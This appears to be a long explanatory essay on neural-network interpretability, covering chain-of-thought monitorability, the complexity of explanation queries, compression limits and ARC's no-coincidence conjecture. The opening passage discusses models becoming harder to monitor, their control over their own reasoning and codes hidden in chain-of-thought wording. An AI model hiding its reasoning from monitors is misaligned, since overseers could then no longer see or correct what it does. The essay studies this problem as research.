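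The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because Sol might reveal less than Luna even if few people worry about it. Shorter reasoning also doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which describes lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". If Astra is harder to monitor even when it writes as much as Sol, something else must have changed, and an obvious candidate is its greater control over its chain of thought.

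Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three explanations for why monitoring is becoming less reliable, none of them architectural:

- Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep training from influencing the reasoning too.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning process.
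- Better pretraining has made them more capable without any written reasoning.

Pachocki is in a much better position than outsiders to know what changed. But extra depth would also make a model more capable without written reasoning, so his last explanation doesn't rule out that looping contributed. Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Raschka is right that nobody has shown it to be the cause. Astra and Sol also differ in their training, and outsiders can't separate the effects of training and depth without a version of Astra that has the same training but less depth.

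### When every step is readable but the reasoning is not

A low opaque serial depth only shows that a model has to write something down during long reasoning. The words might not have their usual meaning. One way to check is to reword the chain of thought without changing its ordinary meaning. If the model relied on a code hidden in the wording, this should destroy the code and reduce performance. But performance can also fall for harmless reasons. Sheffield and colleagues cite experiments in which rewording removed hedges such as "perhaps" and made models moderately worse at reasoning.

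Even when people understand every value, they may not know how the model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues distinguish *variable transparency*, understanding snapshots of a computation, from *algorithmic transparency*, being able to reconstruct the process from those snapshots. Ordinary chains of thought often provide both, because models learn to imitate people who explain their reasoning in order. Text diffusion can provide variable transparency without algorithmic transparency.

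Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer first and explain afterwards. In an early draft, its leading guess was 12. It changed this to 9, worked out the square roots in the explanation below, and then corrected the answer to 8. In the finished text, the explanation looks like a justification added after the answer, although the model wrote part of it before reaching the correct answer.

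In another test, the model had to continue a Fibonacci-like number sequence, in which each term depends on earlier ones, while replacing any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was readable in the drafts and necessary for the calculation, but a monitor that saw only the finished text could not have detected it.

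## Computational complexity: how hard it is to answer questions about a model

Researchers can try to learn how a model reached an answer by reading what it writes. They can also have a program search for answers to precise questions about the trained model, such as which inputs were enough to fix its decision. A program isn't limited by human memory, but some searches would take any known program longer than the age of the universe. A search can be easy even when there are many candidates, as in the example of the shuffled pack of cards. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs, gives better evidence than the number of candidates about whether a shortcut is likely to exist.

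*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing kinds of model by how hard it is to answer a given question about their decisions. If the question is in a strictly easier complexity class for decision trees than for neural networks, then decision trees count as more interpretable with respect to that question. The researchers wanted to know whether this definition would agree with common beliefs, such as that linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks.

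### Three questions about one decision

Barceló and colleagues call such a question an *explainability query*. Their example is a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. The editor might tell a rejected author that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance, which answers a *minimum change* query. The editor might instead give a *sufficient reason* by explaining that the journal rejects any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else is in it. Or the author might learn that the journal accepts only one in twenty of the papers that never cite it. This answer comes from *counting completions*, which are the ways to fill in the inputs that a question leaves open.

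Here are the same queries for the first alarm, which sounds when both sensors of at least one pair are on. The sensors read 1, 1, 0, 0:

| Query | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | How few sensors have to change to alter the output? | One (sensor 1 or sensor 2) |
| Minimum sufficient reason | How few sensors fix the output, whatever the others read? | Two (sensors 1 and 2) |
| Counting completions | If only x1 = 1 is fixed, how many settings of the other sensors sound the alarm? | 5 of 8 |

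For the last answer, four of the eight settings have sensor 2 on, and all four sound the alarm. Of the four with sensor 2 off, only the one with both sensors 3 and 4 on sounds it.

### Grades of difficulty

Complexity theorists usually restate the first two queries as yes-or-no questions, such as "Can changing at most k inputs alter the output?" They then sort problems into classes:

- *P* contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With 100 inputs, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them. Trying every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs takes about 10³⁰.
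- *NP* contains the problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take far longer. Minimum change is an example. Given a changed input, anyone can run the model on it and see whether the output differs.
- *coNP* is the mirror image, in which a quick check can confirm a "no". One counterexample is enough to show that a set of inputs is not a sufficient reason.
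- The *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*, written Σ₂, contains problems about whether some choice works against every possible reply. To find a small sufficient reason, one has to choose a set of inputs that fixes the output for every setting of the others, so even checking a candidate can be hard.
- *#P* contains problems about how many solutions there are. Complexity theorists believe these are harder still.

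A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Nobody has found a fast method for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. The results below assume that none exists and that the higher classes are harder.

### Trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The first is the *decision diagram*, a flowchart of tests in which no path tests the same input twice. A decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never rejoin. The second is the *perceptron*, a linear model that answers yes if its weighted total reaches a threshold. The third is a multilayer network of ReLU neurons, like the alarm's.

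| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every query is at least as hard to answer for multilayer networks as for decision diagrams or perceptrons, as most people would expect. But neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons are easier on every query, because finding minimum sufficient reasons is easier for perceptrons and counting is easier for decision diagrams.

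The alarm shows why counting is easy for a diagram. Its flowchart tests sensor 1 and, if that is on, sensor 2. If both are on, the alarm sounds. Otherwise the flowchart moves on to sensors 3 and 4. Working backwards, half of the settings of sensors 3 and 4 fail at sensor 3 and another quarter at sensor 4, so a quarter of them sound the alarm. From the test of sensor 2, half of the settings sound it at once and the other half lead to sensor 3:

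½ + ½ × ¼ = ⅝

This is the 5 of 8 from before, and it took one short calculation per test. The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find because it has to block every path to the opposite answer, and there may be several places to block each one. When many paths overlap, we know of no shortcut for finding the fewest inputs that block them all.

For a perceptron, a program can rank the inputs by how strongly each one supports the current decision. Suppose the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 5, and the input is 1, 1, 0, 0. The total is 7, so the answer is yes. Changing the first input lowers the total to 3 and reverses the decision. Keeping only the first input fixed guarantees a total of at least 4, which is too low, but keeping the first two fixed guarantees at least 7, so they are the smallest sufficient reason. Counting how many combinations of weights reach the threshold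 is harder because the ranking doesn't help, and with long, irregular weights there may be no quick way to do it.

In practice, this disadvantage of perceptrons is smaller than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues show that counting becomes easy if the weights are whole numbers of moderate size. Even when the weights have many digits, a program can quickly estimate the count to any chosen accuracy. Neither result holds for multilayer networks.

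Minimum change queries are hard to answer for multilayer networks because these networks can compute any logical formula. The neuron h1 computes AND, and relu(1 − x) computes NOT. Someone with a difficult logic puzzle could therefore build a network that outputs 1 only for a correct solution, give it an incorrect solution, and ask whether any change to the input would change the output. A fast method for answering minimum change queries would also solve the puzzle quickly.

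This means that the comparison is partly between models of unequal ability. No perceptron can compute the first alarm's rule, for example. The inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 would both have to reach the threshold, while 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 would both have to fall short, but the two pairs of inputs have the same combined total. A decision tree can compute any rule, though it may have to be enormous. With forty sensors in twenty pairs, a tree for the alarm needs over a million leaves, while a network needs only twenty hidden neurons. Complexity classes measure effort relative to the size of the model, so a query that is "easy" for trees may still take a long time on this one. (A diagram whose branches rejoin needs only forty tests.)

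These results matter in practice because regulators may want companies to provide such answers. For example, a rejected loan applicant might ask for the smallest change that would have led to approval. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews results on explanations of this kind and finds that they are often hard to compute and, under certain assumptions, hard even to approximate.

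### Whether shallow networks are easier

The classes above can't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because all the hardness results for networks already hold for a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used *parameterized complexity*, the study of what makes a hard problem hard.

Suppose a town wants to put cameras at no more than k junctions so that every street has a camera on at least one end. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete, but one method takes about 2ᵏ steps multiplied by the size of the map. With ten cameras and a map of size one million, that is about a billion steps, which is manageable. Such a problem is called *fixed-parameter tractable*, because the explosive growth depends only on k. Finding k people in a town who all know one another is also NP-complete, but complexity theorists believe that no comparable method exists for it.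 Even with only 1,000 people, there are more than 10²³ groups of ten to consider.

Problems that seem not to be fixed-parameter tractable have levels of difficulty too. The depth theorem uses a series of levels based on circuits of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Level t corresponds roughly to circuits of depth t. Barceló and colleagues proved that, for networks with 3t + 3 layers, minimum change is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7:

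| Layers | At least as hard as level | No harder than level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 10 |
| 33 | 10 | 37 |
| 36 | 11 | 40 |

The minimum-change problem is at most at level 10 for 6-layer networks and at least at level 11 for 36-layer networks. If each level is strictly harder than the one before, 6-layer networks are more interpretable than 36-layer networks with respect to minimum change. The theorem does not establish a difference between 6 and 33 layers, because both could be at level 10.

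The result depends on the levels all being different, which complexity theorists generally assume but nobody has proved. It also requires that the number of digits in each weight grow at most with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Minimum change is probably not fixed-parameter tractable even for 6 layers, so "more interpretable" here doesn't mean easy to interpret.

The theorem is the clearest formal support for the belief that depth makes networks harder to explain, but it covers only one query. It concerns questions about a decision, whereas opaque serial depth limits how much reasoning can happen between readable steps. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that finding a small sufficient reason is already NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, and removing that layer would leave only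 a perceptron.

### One decision or every decision

All the queries so far are *local*, meaning that they concern one decision. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied *global* versions as well. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs that always determines the output, so the model could ignore all the others without changing any decision. One might expect this to be harder to find than an explanation of a single case, but that depends on the model:

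| Smallest sufficient reason | For one decision | For every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Perceptrons | P | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂-complete | coNP-complete |

The global version is easier for diagrams and networks because it has only one minimal answer, whereas a single decision can have a huge number of them. When all forty sensors of the large alarm are off, one sensor from each pair is enough to guarantee silence, and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to choose them. The global answer is all forty sensors, since each matters for some combination of readings. A program can find it by trying to drop one input at a time, and it will end up with the same set whatever order it uses.

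For a perceptron, it is hard to test whether an input can ever change the decision. Suppose all the weights are whole numbers and one input has a weight of 1. That input matters only if some combination of the other weights adds up to exactly one less than the threshold. Finding out whether such a combination exists is the subset sum problem, a classic hard problem. A linear model's weights therefore show how much each input contributed to one decision, but they don't make it easy to see whether an input could affect any decision.

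A global sufficient reason, however, lists only the inputs that a model uses, not what the model does with them. For example, the pair alarm and the parity alarm have the same list.

### Which inputs an explanation has to cover

The difficulty also depends on which inputs count as possible. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines when removing a sensor or an input field leaves a system's decisions unchanged. For a system described by a compact circuit, checking that even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete.

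One of Simas's examples is a classifier of handwritten digits that takes images divided into sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. An explanation using only eleven blocks recovered every prediction on 510 held-out images, but fifteen blocks were necessary over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas found two images that differ only in blocks outside the original eleven but receive different predictions.

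The full check was possible because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf covers a "box" of images with the same prediction, so a program can test whether a set of blocks is sufficient without looking at 4.3 billion images. It only has to compare pairs of leaves with different predictions and see whether any two boxes overlap on all the blocks in the set.

Most of those 4.3 billion images look nothing like a digit, though, and a user may not care about them. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) discusses a decision tree that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. Under the usual definition, a set of pixels is a sufficient reason only if the decision would survive any change to the other pixels, including unrealistic changes such as adding part of a cat. An explanation that ignored unrealistic images would be more useful, but it requires a way to recognize which images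 are realistic. If a neural network does this, explaining the tree becomes as hard as explaining a network. Minimum change goes from P to NP-complete, and counting completions goes from P to #P-complete.

Perceptrons lose their advantage even sooner, because minimum change becomes NP-complete when one perceptron classifies inputs and another is used to identify the realistic ones. The ranking of architectures in the original table therefore holds only for explanations that cover every possible input, which often aren't the explanations people want.

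Another option is to use a fixed set of real examples and require an explanation to hold only with a chosen probability. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) showed that this makes some global explanations easy to compute even when the local ones stay hard. This table uses the alarm to show why. Some sensors keep their readings while the others vary at random. The middle column gives the chance that the alarm stays silent, as it does for the input 1, 0, 0, 0. The last column gives the chance that the output stays the same, averaged over all 16 inputs.

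| Sensors kept | Input 1, 0, 0, 0 | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.81 |
| All four | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, keeping sensor 1 lowers the chance of silence, because a sensor that is on makes the alarm more likely. The average, however, never falls when a sensor is added. This property, called monotonicity, makes a simple search reliable. A program can start with all the inputs and drop them one at a time until dropping any other would take the average below the target. Monotonicity guarantees that dropping several more at once would also take it below the target. A single decision has no such guarantee. If the target is 0.5, keeping only sensor 1 fails, but keeping no sensors succeeds.

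With a fixed dataset, this method takes polynomial time for any model whose outputs can be computed in polynomial time, including neural networks. Nothing can be removed from the set it finds, but a smaller set may exist. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard for neural networks and for groups of decision trees.

This is encouraging for anyone who needs an explanation of a large model, but less helpful for comparing architectures, because a query that is easy for every model can't distinguish between them. The method needs only the model's outputs on the dataset, not its weights. An explanation that covers only a dataset can also fail on inputs outside it, as Simas's eleven blocks did.

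### Many small models

If large models are hard to explain, one might try combining small ones instead. A random forest, for example, takes a majority vote among many decision trees. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), Bassan, Amir and colleagues studied how the size and number of the component models affect how hard the ensemble is to explain.

The minimum-change problem is in P for a single tree but NP-complete for a forest, even when no tree exceeds a fixed small size. Each small tree can check one condition of a logic puzzle, and the forest's vote can then depend on whether enough conditions hold. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding a smallest sufficient reason in a forest also remains hard when both the trees and the explanation are small.

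Reducing the number of trees does help, because a program can then check every way of choosing one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, but 100 such trees give 10²⁰⁰. For any fixed number of trees, most of the queries therefore take polynomial time, although the exponent grows with the number of trees. The exception is finding a minimum sufficient reason, which is NP-hard even for one tree. Bassan and colleagues conclude that explanations are easier to compute for a few deep trees than for many shallow ones.

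For linear models, by contrast, two are enough to make minimum change NP-complete. Suppose one model answers yes if a weighted total is at least 100, and the other answers yes if the same total is at most 100. Both answer yes only when the total is exactly 100. Finding inputs that give this total is the same problem that made global explanations of perceptrons difficult.

These results weaken the simplest argument for modularity, that a system is easy to understand if each of its parts is. Simon's argument also required the parts to interact weakly. The trees in a forest are not connected, but whether one tree's vote matters depends on the other votes. A reader could understand every tree and still not know what would change the forest's decision.

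### Finding circuits

The queries so far treat a decision as a matter of inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is more concerned with the neurons in between, and Adolfi and colleagues worked out how hard it is to find the sets of neurons that its researchers look for in multilayer networks:

| What to find | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that gives the network's output on its own | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
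| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that carries one input's output over to other inputs when its activations are copied | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Neurons that respond to one list of inputs and not to another | P | Unknown |

The last row helps explain why researchers have made more progress in finding neurons that respond to a concept than in finding complete circuits. A program can find such neurons just by running the network on both lists and comparing activations with a threshold, but it may have to consider how a great many neurons behave together to find the smallest circuit.

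The first problem stays hard even for shallow networks with few inputs and outputs, small weights and small circuits. The network's width can still grow, and with it the number of possible circuits. This matters for designs such as weight-sparse transformers, which use extra width to keep features apart. For the first three problems in the table, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out five kinds of approximation as general solutions, including methods that may return a somewhat larger circuit and methods that may occasionally be wrong.

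Finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit is a useful problem that is easy to solve. Such a circuit gives the right output for one input and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. A program can find one by removing neurons in any order until the output changes, then restoring the last neuron removed. In the alarm network with input 1, 1, 0, 0, removing h2 changes nothing and then removing h1 silences the alarm, so the program returns h1 alone, which is the ideal answer. If it had removed h1 first, the alarm would have gone silent at once, and the program would have returned both neurons with h1 marked as essential. That answer is also correct, but it includes h2, which contributes nothing.

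Adolfi and colleagues think this is roughly what existing tools do. A well-known method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general but well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This could explain why such tools often produce circuits with unnecessary parts, and why their results vary between tasks. The gap between one input and all inputs may also explain why some circuits work on the examples used to find them but fail on others, as many of Drori's pronoun circuits did.

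In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), the same three researchers had already criticized the idea that networks must be easy to reverse-engineer because scientists can observe and alter every neuron. Full access removes the difficulty of measurement, a serious obstacle in studying brains, but the search remains hard.

### Worst cases and human readers

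All these hardness results concern the worst case. The first alarm is a multilayer network, yet anyone who knows its rule can answer every query about it in seconds. When a query is NP-complete for a class of models, it is presumably hard for some of them, but it may not be hard for the networks that training produces. Programs called SAT solvers also handle many large NP-complete problems well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues recommend trying them on the local versions of circuit discovery. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise aims to find circuits with provable guarantees.

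Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because nobody yet knows what special structure trained networks have. They agree that some networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often give unfaithful or inconsistent results. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since poor design could also explain why those methods fail. The circuits in weight-sparse transformers suggest that training can produce networks whose circuits are easier to find.

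Under worst-case theory, dense and sparse networks are in the same complexity class, even though Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in the sparse ones. Turning a logic puzzle into a network requires no more than two incoming connections per neuron, so minimum change remains NP-complete even for extremely sparse networks. To explain the difference, a theory would have to describe typical trained networks, or identify a measurable property that is small in some of them and controls how hard the search is. Barceló and colleagues also suggest this as a way to improve their framework.

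They acknowledge that the ranking also depends on the choice of query. Perceptrons can rank above or below decision trees, depending on which query is chosen. This is a weakness in a general definition of interpretability, but less of one for someone who knows which question they need answered. A bank that has to tell customers how to get a loan approved should care about the minimum change query and may not need the others.

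The harder problem is that complexity measures the work of producing an answer, not whether people can understand it. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a comparison between a formal concept of interpretability and common beliefs about the subjective one, and don't claim to have found the right definition. A program can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron's decision, but if the perceptron has 10,000 inputs, the reason might list thousands of them. There is some evidence that short explanations of this kind help people. Bassan and colleagues cite studies in which sufficient and contrastive reasons helped people predict a model's behaviour better than scores for each input did.

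The parity alarm, which sounds when an odd number of its forty sensors are on, is an extreme case. Changing any one reading changes the output, the only sufficient reason for a decision is the full set of forty readings, and if any sensor is left open, exactly half of the completions sound the alarm. Anyone who knows the rule can answer these queries immediately. But someone who received only the answers, one decision at a time, would get a list of forty readings each time and might never work out the rule.

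## Compression: when a short explanation exists

The parity alarm's rule is hard to find from examples, but it is short, whereas most possible alarms have no short rule. A rule for 20 sensors determines whether the alarm sounds for each of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of readings. Each possible list of these outcomes is a different rule, so there are 2^1,048,576 rules. With n sensors, there are 2^(2^n).

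There are far fewer short descriptions than rules. In any language written in bits, fewer than 2^k descriptions are shorter than k bits, and each describes at most one rule. So fewer than one 20-sensor rule in 10³⁰ has a description more than 100 bits shorter than the full list of answers. Describing any of the others takes about a million bits.

No architecture can change this, because the argument is about the rule, not the device that computes it. Architecture only affects which rules a network can compute and which it is likely to learn. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that one hidden layer of 2^(n−1) neurons is enough to compute every rule with n inputs. For 20 sensors that is 524,288 neurons, so a network this wide can compute all the unexplainable rules. A network with only 10,000 weights of 16 bits each can compute almost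 none of them, because its weights already describe its rule in 160,000 bits. But nobody can read 160,000 bits of weights, so we can interpret the network only if it has learned a rule with much more structure than its size guarantees.

### What a simpler explanation must get wrong

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program written in one language can run in another with an added interpreter, which is the same for every function. This constant hardly matters for a function that needs a billion bits, but it can be longer than a one-line rule. Similarly, a reader may spend longer learning a network's concepts than following an explanation that uses them. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers estimate it with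 compression software.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. Rao proves that if the explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a constant, the two must disagree on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation would be a program for the model's function that is shorter than the shortest possible one.

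The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program for the function, not with the network. This distinguishes it from Rudin's similar-sounding argument that a perfectly faithful explanation would have to equal the original. A network with thousands of arbitrary-looking weights might compute exactly the forty-sensor pair rule. The one-sentence rule would then be a perfect explanation, and the theorem would rule out only shorter ones.

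The theorem also doesn't limit how rare the disagreements can be, so one wrong answer in a million would satisfy it. Rao argues that the average error must be above zero, but an explanation that is wrong only about inputs that never occur has an average error of zero.

For a random 20-sensor rule, by contrast, Rao's proof shows that any explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits almost certainly gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. Rao states the result for explanations of up to nearly a million bits, but that can't be right, because 800,000 bits are enough to list the answers for 800,000 inputs, and guessing the rest would give an error rate of about 12%.

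Rao concludes from results like these that no regulation can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. That would be true if capable models resembled random functions. The theorems don't establish how closely they do, which depends on what the models have learned.

### Why trained networks are not random functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied this with functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations. That leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 combinations. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple.

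To find out why, the researchers gave untrained networks random weights 100 million times and recorded which functions they computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. They measured complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten a function's list of 128 outputs. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so a network will mostly compute complex functions unless its bias toward simple ones is very strong.

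Networks with tanh activations preferred simple functions more strongly when their starting weights were small. When the starting weights were spread eight times as widely, the trained networks usually settled on functions more complex than the target and made more mistakes on simple targets. In ReLU networks, the spread of the starting weights made almost no difference. So the activation function, which is part of the architecture, affects how reliably a network learns a simple function. The data matter too, because every network did badly on very complex targets.

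This is evidence that trained networks often compute functions with short descriptions, at least at this tiny scale. Those descriptions may still be hard to see in the weights. For example, the mixed and unmixed lamp networks compute the same simple function, but only the unmixed one is easy to read.

A network's compressibility can also change while its architecture stays the same. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems to only memorize its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new examples right. The network's measured description length typically falls at the same time.

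### Whether anything but the training recipe is compact

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that networks with broad abilities have short descriptions. They contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. In Go, any small set of such rules leaves out others that still matter a great deal. Recognizing objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything shorter. Balloons, for instance, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them.

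The code that defines and trains a network, on the other hand, can take fewer than 100 lines. Lillicrap and Kording therefore think that, for now, we understand networks best through their architecture, objective and learning rule. On this view, architecture is part of what people can understand, but a better architecture would not make the facts about balloons shorter to state. They offer this as a conjecture and say that a language in which people could write a powerful network directly, without training it, would count against it.

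AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) points out that a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed therefore specifies AlphaZero completely. By Kolmogorov's measure, then, AlphaZero is highly compressible. But running the program repeats the training and produces the same unexplained weights. A useful explanation has to be quick to use as well as short. The post suggests a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

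Another limit of Lillicrap and Kording's balloon argument is that, while strong against a short account of all the facts a network stores, it is weaker against a short account of how the network uses them. A phone book is nearly incompressible, but anyone can learn how to look up a number. If a network stores its facts in a consistent way, researchers could explain the method once and consult individual facts as needed. It is unclear how well large networks separate the facts from the method for using them.

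A more direct reply is to pass their test. Olah and colleagues did so for curve detectors, a small part of a network. The Alignment Research Center, a group that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, has done it for complete but tiny ones. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes three recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest:

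| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Do the researchers understand it? | Accuracy of a version built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Only in part | 99% |

The last row shows that the test is not enough, because knowing one way to do the task did not tell the researchers how this network does it. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, approximately tracks the largest positive number so far, leaving out the most recent. They extended the idea into a network of 22 neurons that performs better than the trained one. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to their own, and most of the 11 they had not explained were densely connected.

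The researchers also measure understanding in bits. They add the surprise in the facts an explanation relies on to the surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. The total should be no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. For the smallest network, they counted 14 facts about the signs and sizes of weights, 4 comparisons, and two near-equalities worth 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits. Training plausibly had to tune the network about that precisely.

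The explanation of the smallest network covers its behaviour case by case, and the number of cases grows exponentially with depth. For a much deeper network, the same method would produce an "explanation" longer than a list of the weights.

### Short descriptions that nobody can recover

A short description can exist and still be infeasible to find. Suppose an alarm has 256 sensors and sounds for only one secret combination of readings. That combination is all we need to describe when the alarm sounds. But the designer can program the alarm to scramble the readings with a one-way function and compare the result with a stored value. A one-way function is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse, so anyone can read the whole program without learning which combination sets off the alarm.

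Cryptographers want to do something similar for programs in general. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* takes any two programs of the same length that compute the same function and produces versions that nobody can tell apart in a feasible amount of time. One original could be short and tidy, padded with blanks to match the length of a convoluted one. Anyone who could recover the tidy program from its obfuscated version could use the same technique to simplify the convoluted one. According to the Alignment Research Center, most cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible, and it could also hide the algorithm in a neural network.

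Even a correct guess might be hard to confirm. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) concerns circuits in which every step can be undone. As its title indicates, probably no fast method can always tell whether two such circuits compute the same function.

Architecture offers little protection against obfuscation. Even extremely sparse networks can imitate any logical circuit, so they could contain an obfuscated program. A design can exclude such programs only by being too weak to run them. But there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce obfuscated programs, and researchers found readable circuits in the sparse language models. The Alignment Research Center worries about the worst case because it wants methods that would work on a deceptive model. It hopes to avoid the problem by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it appears,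 instead of starting from the finished weights.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

We might expect there to be structure to record because, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed, anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were threes instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits.

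Take a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking algorithm V that runs in polynomial time, receives C and a string of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every C that has property P, there is some advice that makes V accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of C.
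- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The case n = 10 shows how unlikely P is to hold by chance. There are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−1,024), or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. In general, this chance is about e^(−2^n). Some circuits satisfy P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and the advice could be that fact.

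The researchers first considered using circuits that output 1 for every input, but V could check those without advice by trying a few random inputs. With property P and a large n, the exceptions are too rare to find that way.

V also differs from a proof checker because the 99% requirement lets it accept some circuits that lack P. If it had to reject all of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the rest. For an input ending in n zeros, only the middle n bits then affect whether the output also ends in n zeros. Those bits have 2^n settings, each with a 1 in 2^n chance of giving such an output, so P holds by luck about 37% of the time. V has to accept the circuits where P holds, and it may also accept circuits with the same structure where P fails. The advice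 therefore has to show why it would be unsurprising for P to hold, but it doesn't have to prove that P holds.

A trained network also predicts far better than a random one, and it would be an outrageous coincidence for a random network to predict as well. If the conjecture extends to networks, this accuracy has an explanation that a program could check in reasonable time. The argument hardly depends on architecture, which suggests that every design has explanations of this kind. But the extension is an analogy, since the conjecture covers only one property of one kind of circuit. The explanation could also be very long and mean nothing to a person, and the conjecture doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it.

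The conjecture remains unproved, and the researchers suspect that even if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it. Eric Neyman, who works at the centre, reports that small circuits built by one method to have property P had very obvious structure, but structure is easiest to see in small circuits. Jacob Hilton, also of the centre, says the researchers would have to abandon the conjecture if property P turned out to be common among random reversible circuits, which he considers very unlikely. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

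### Explanations for a program to use

In 2025, the centre adopted a more practical test of an explanation. *ARC progress update* proposes that a suitable explanation of a network should let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation. The algorithm must work from the network's structure and never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

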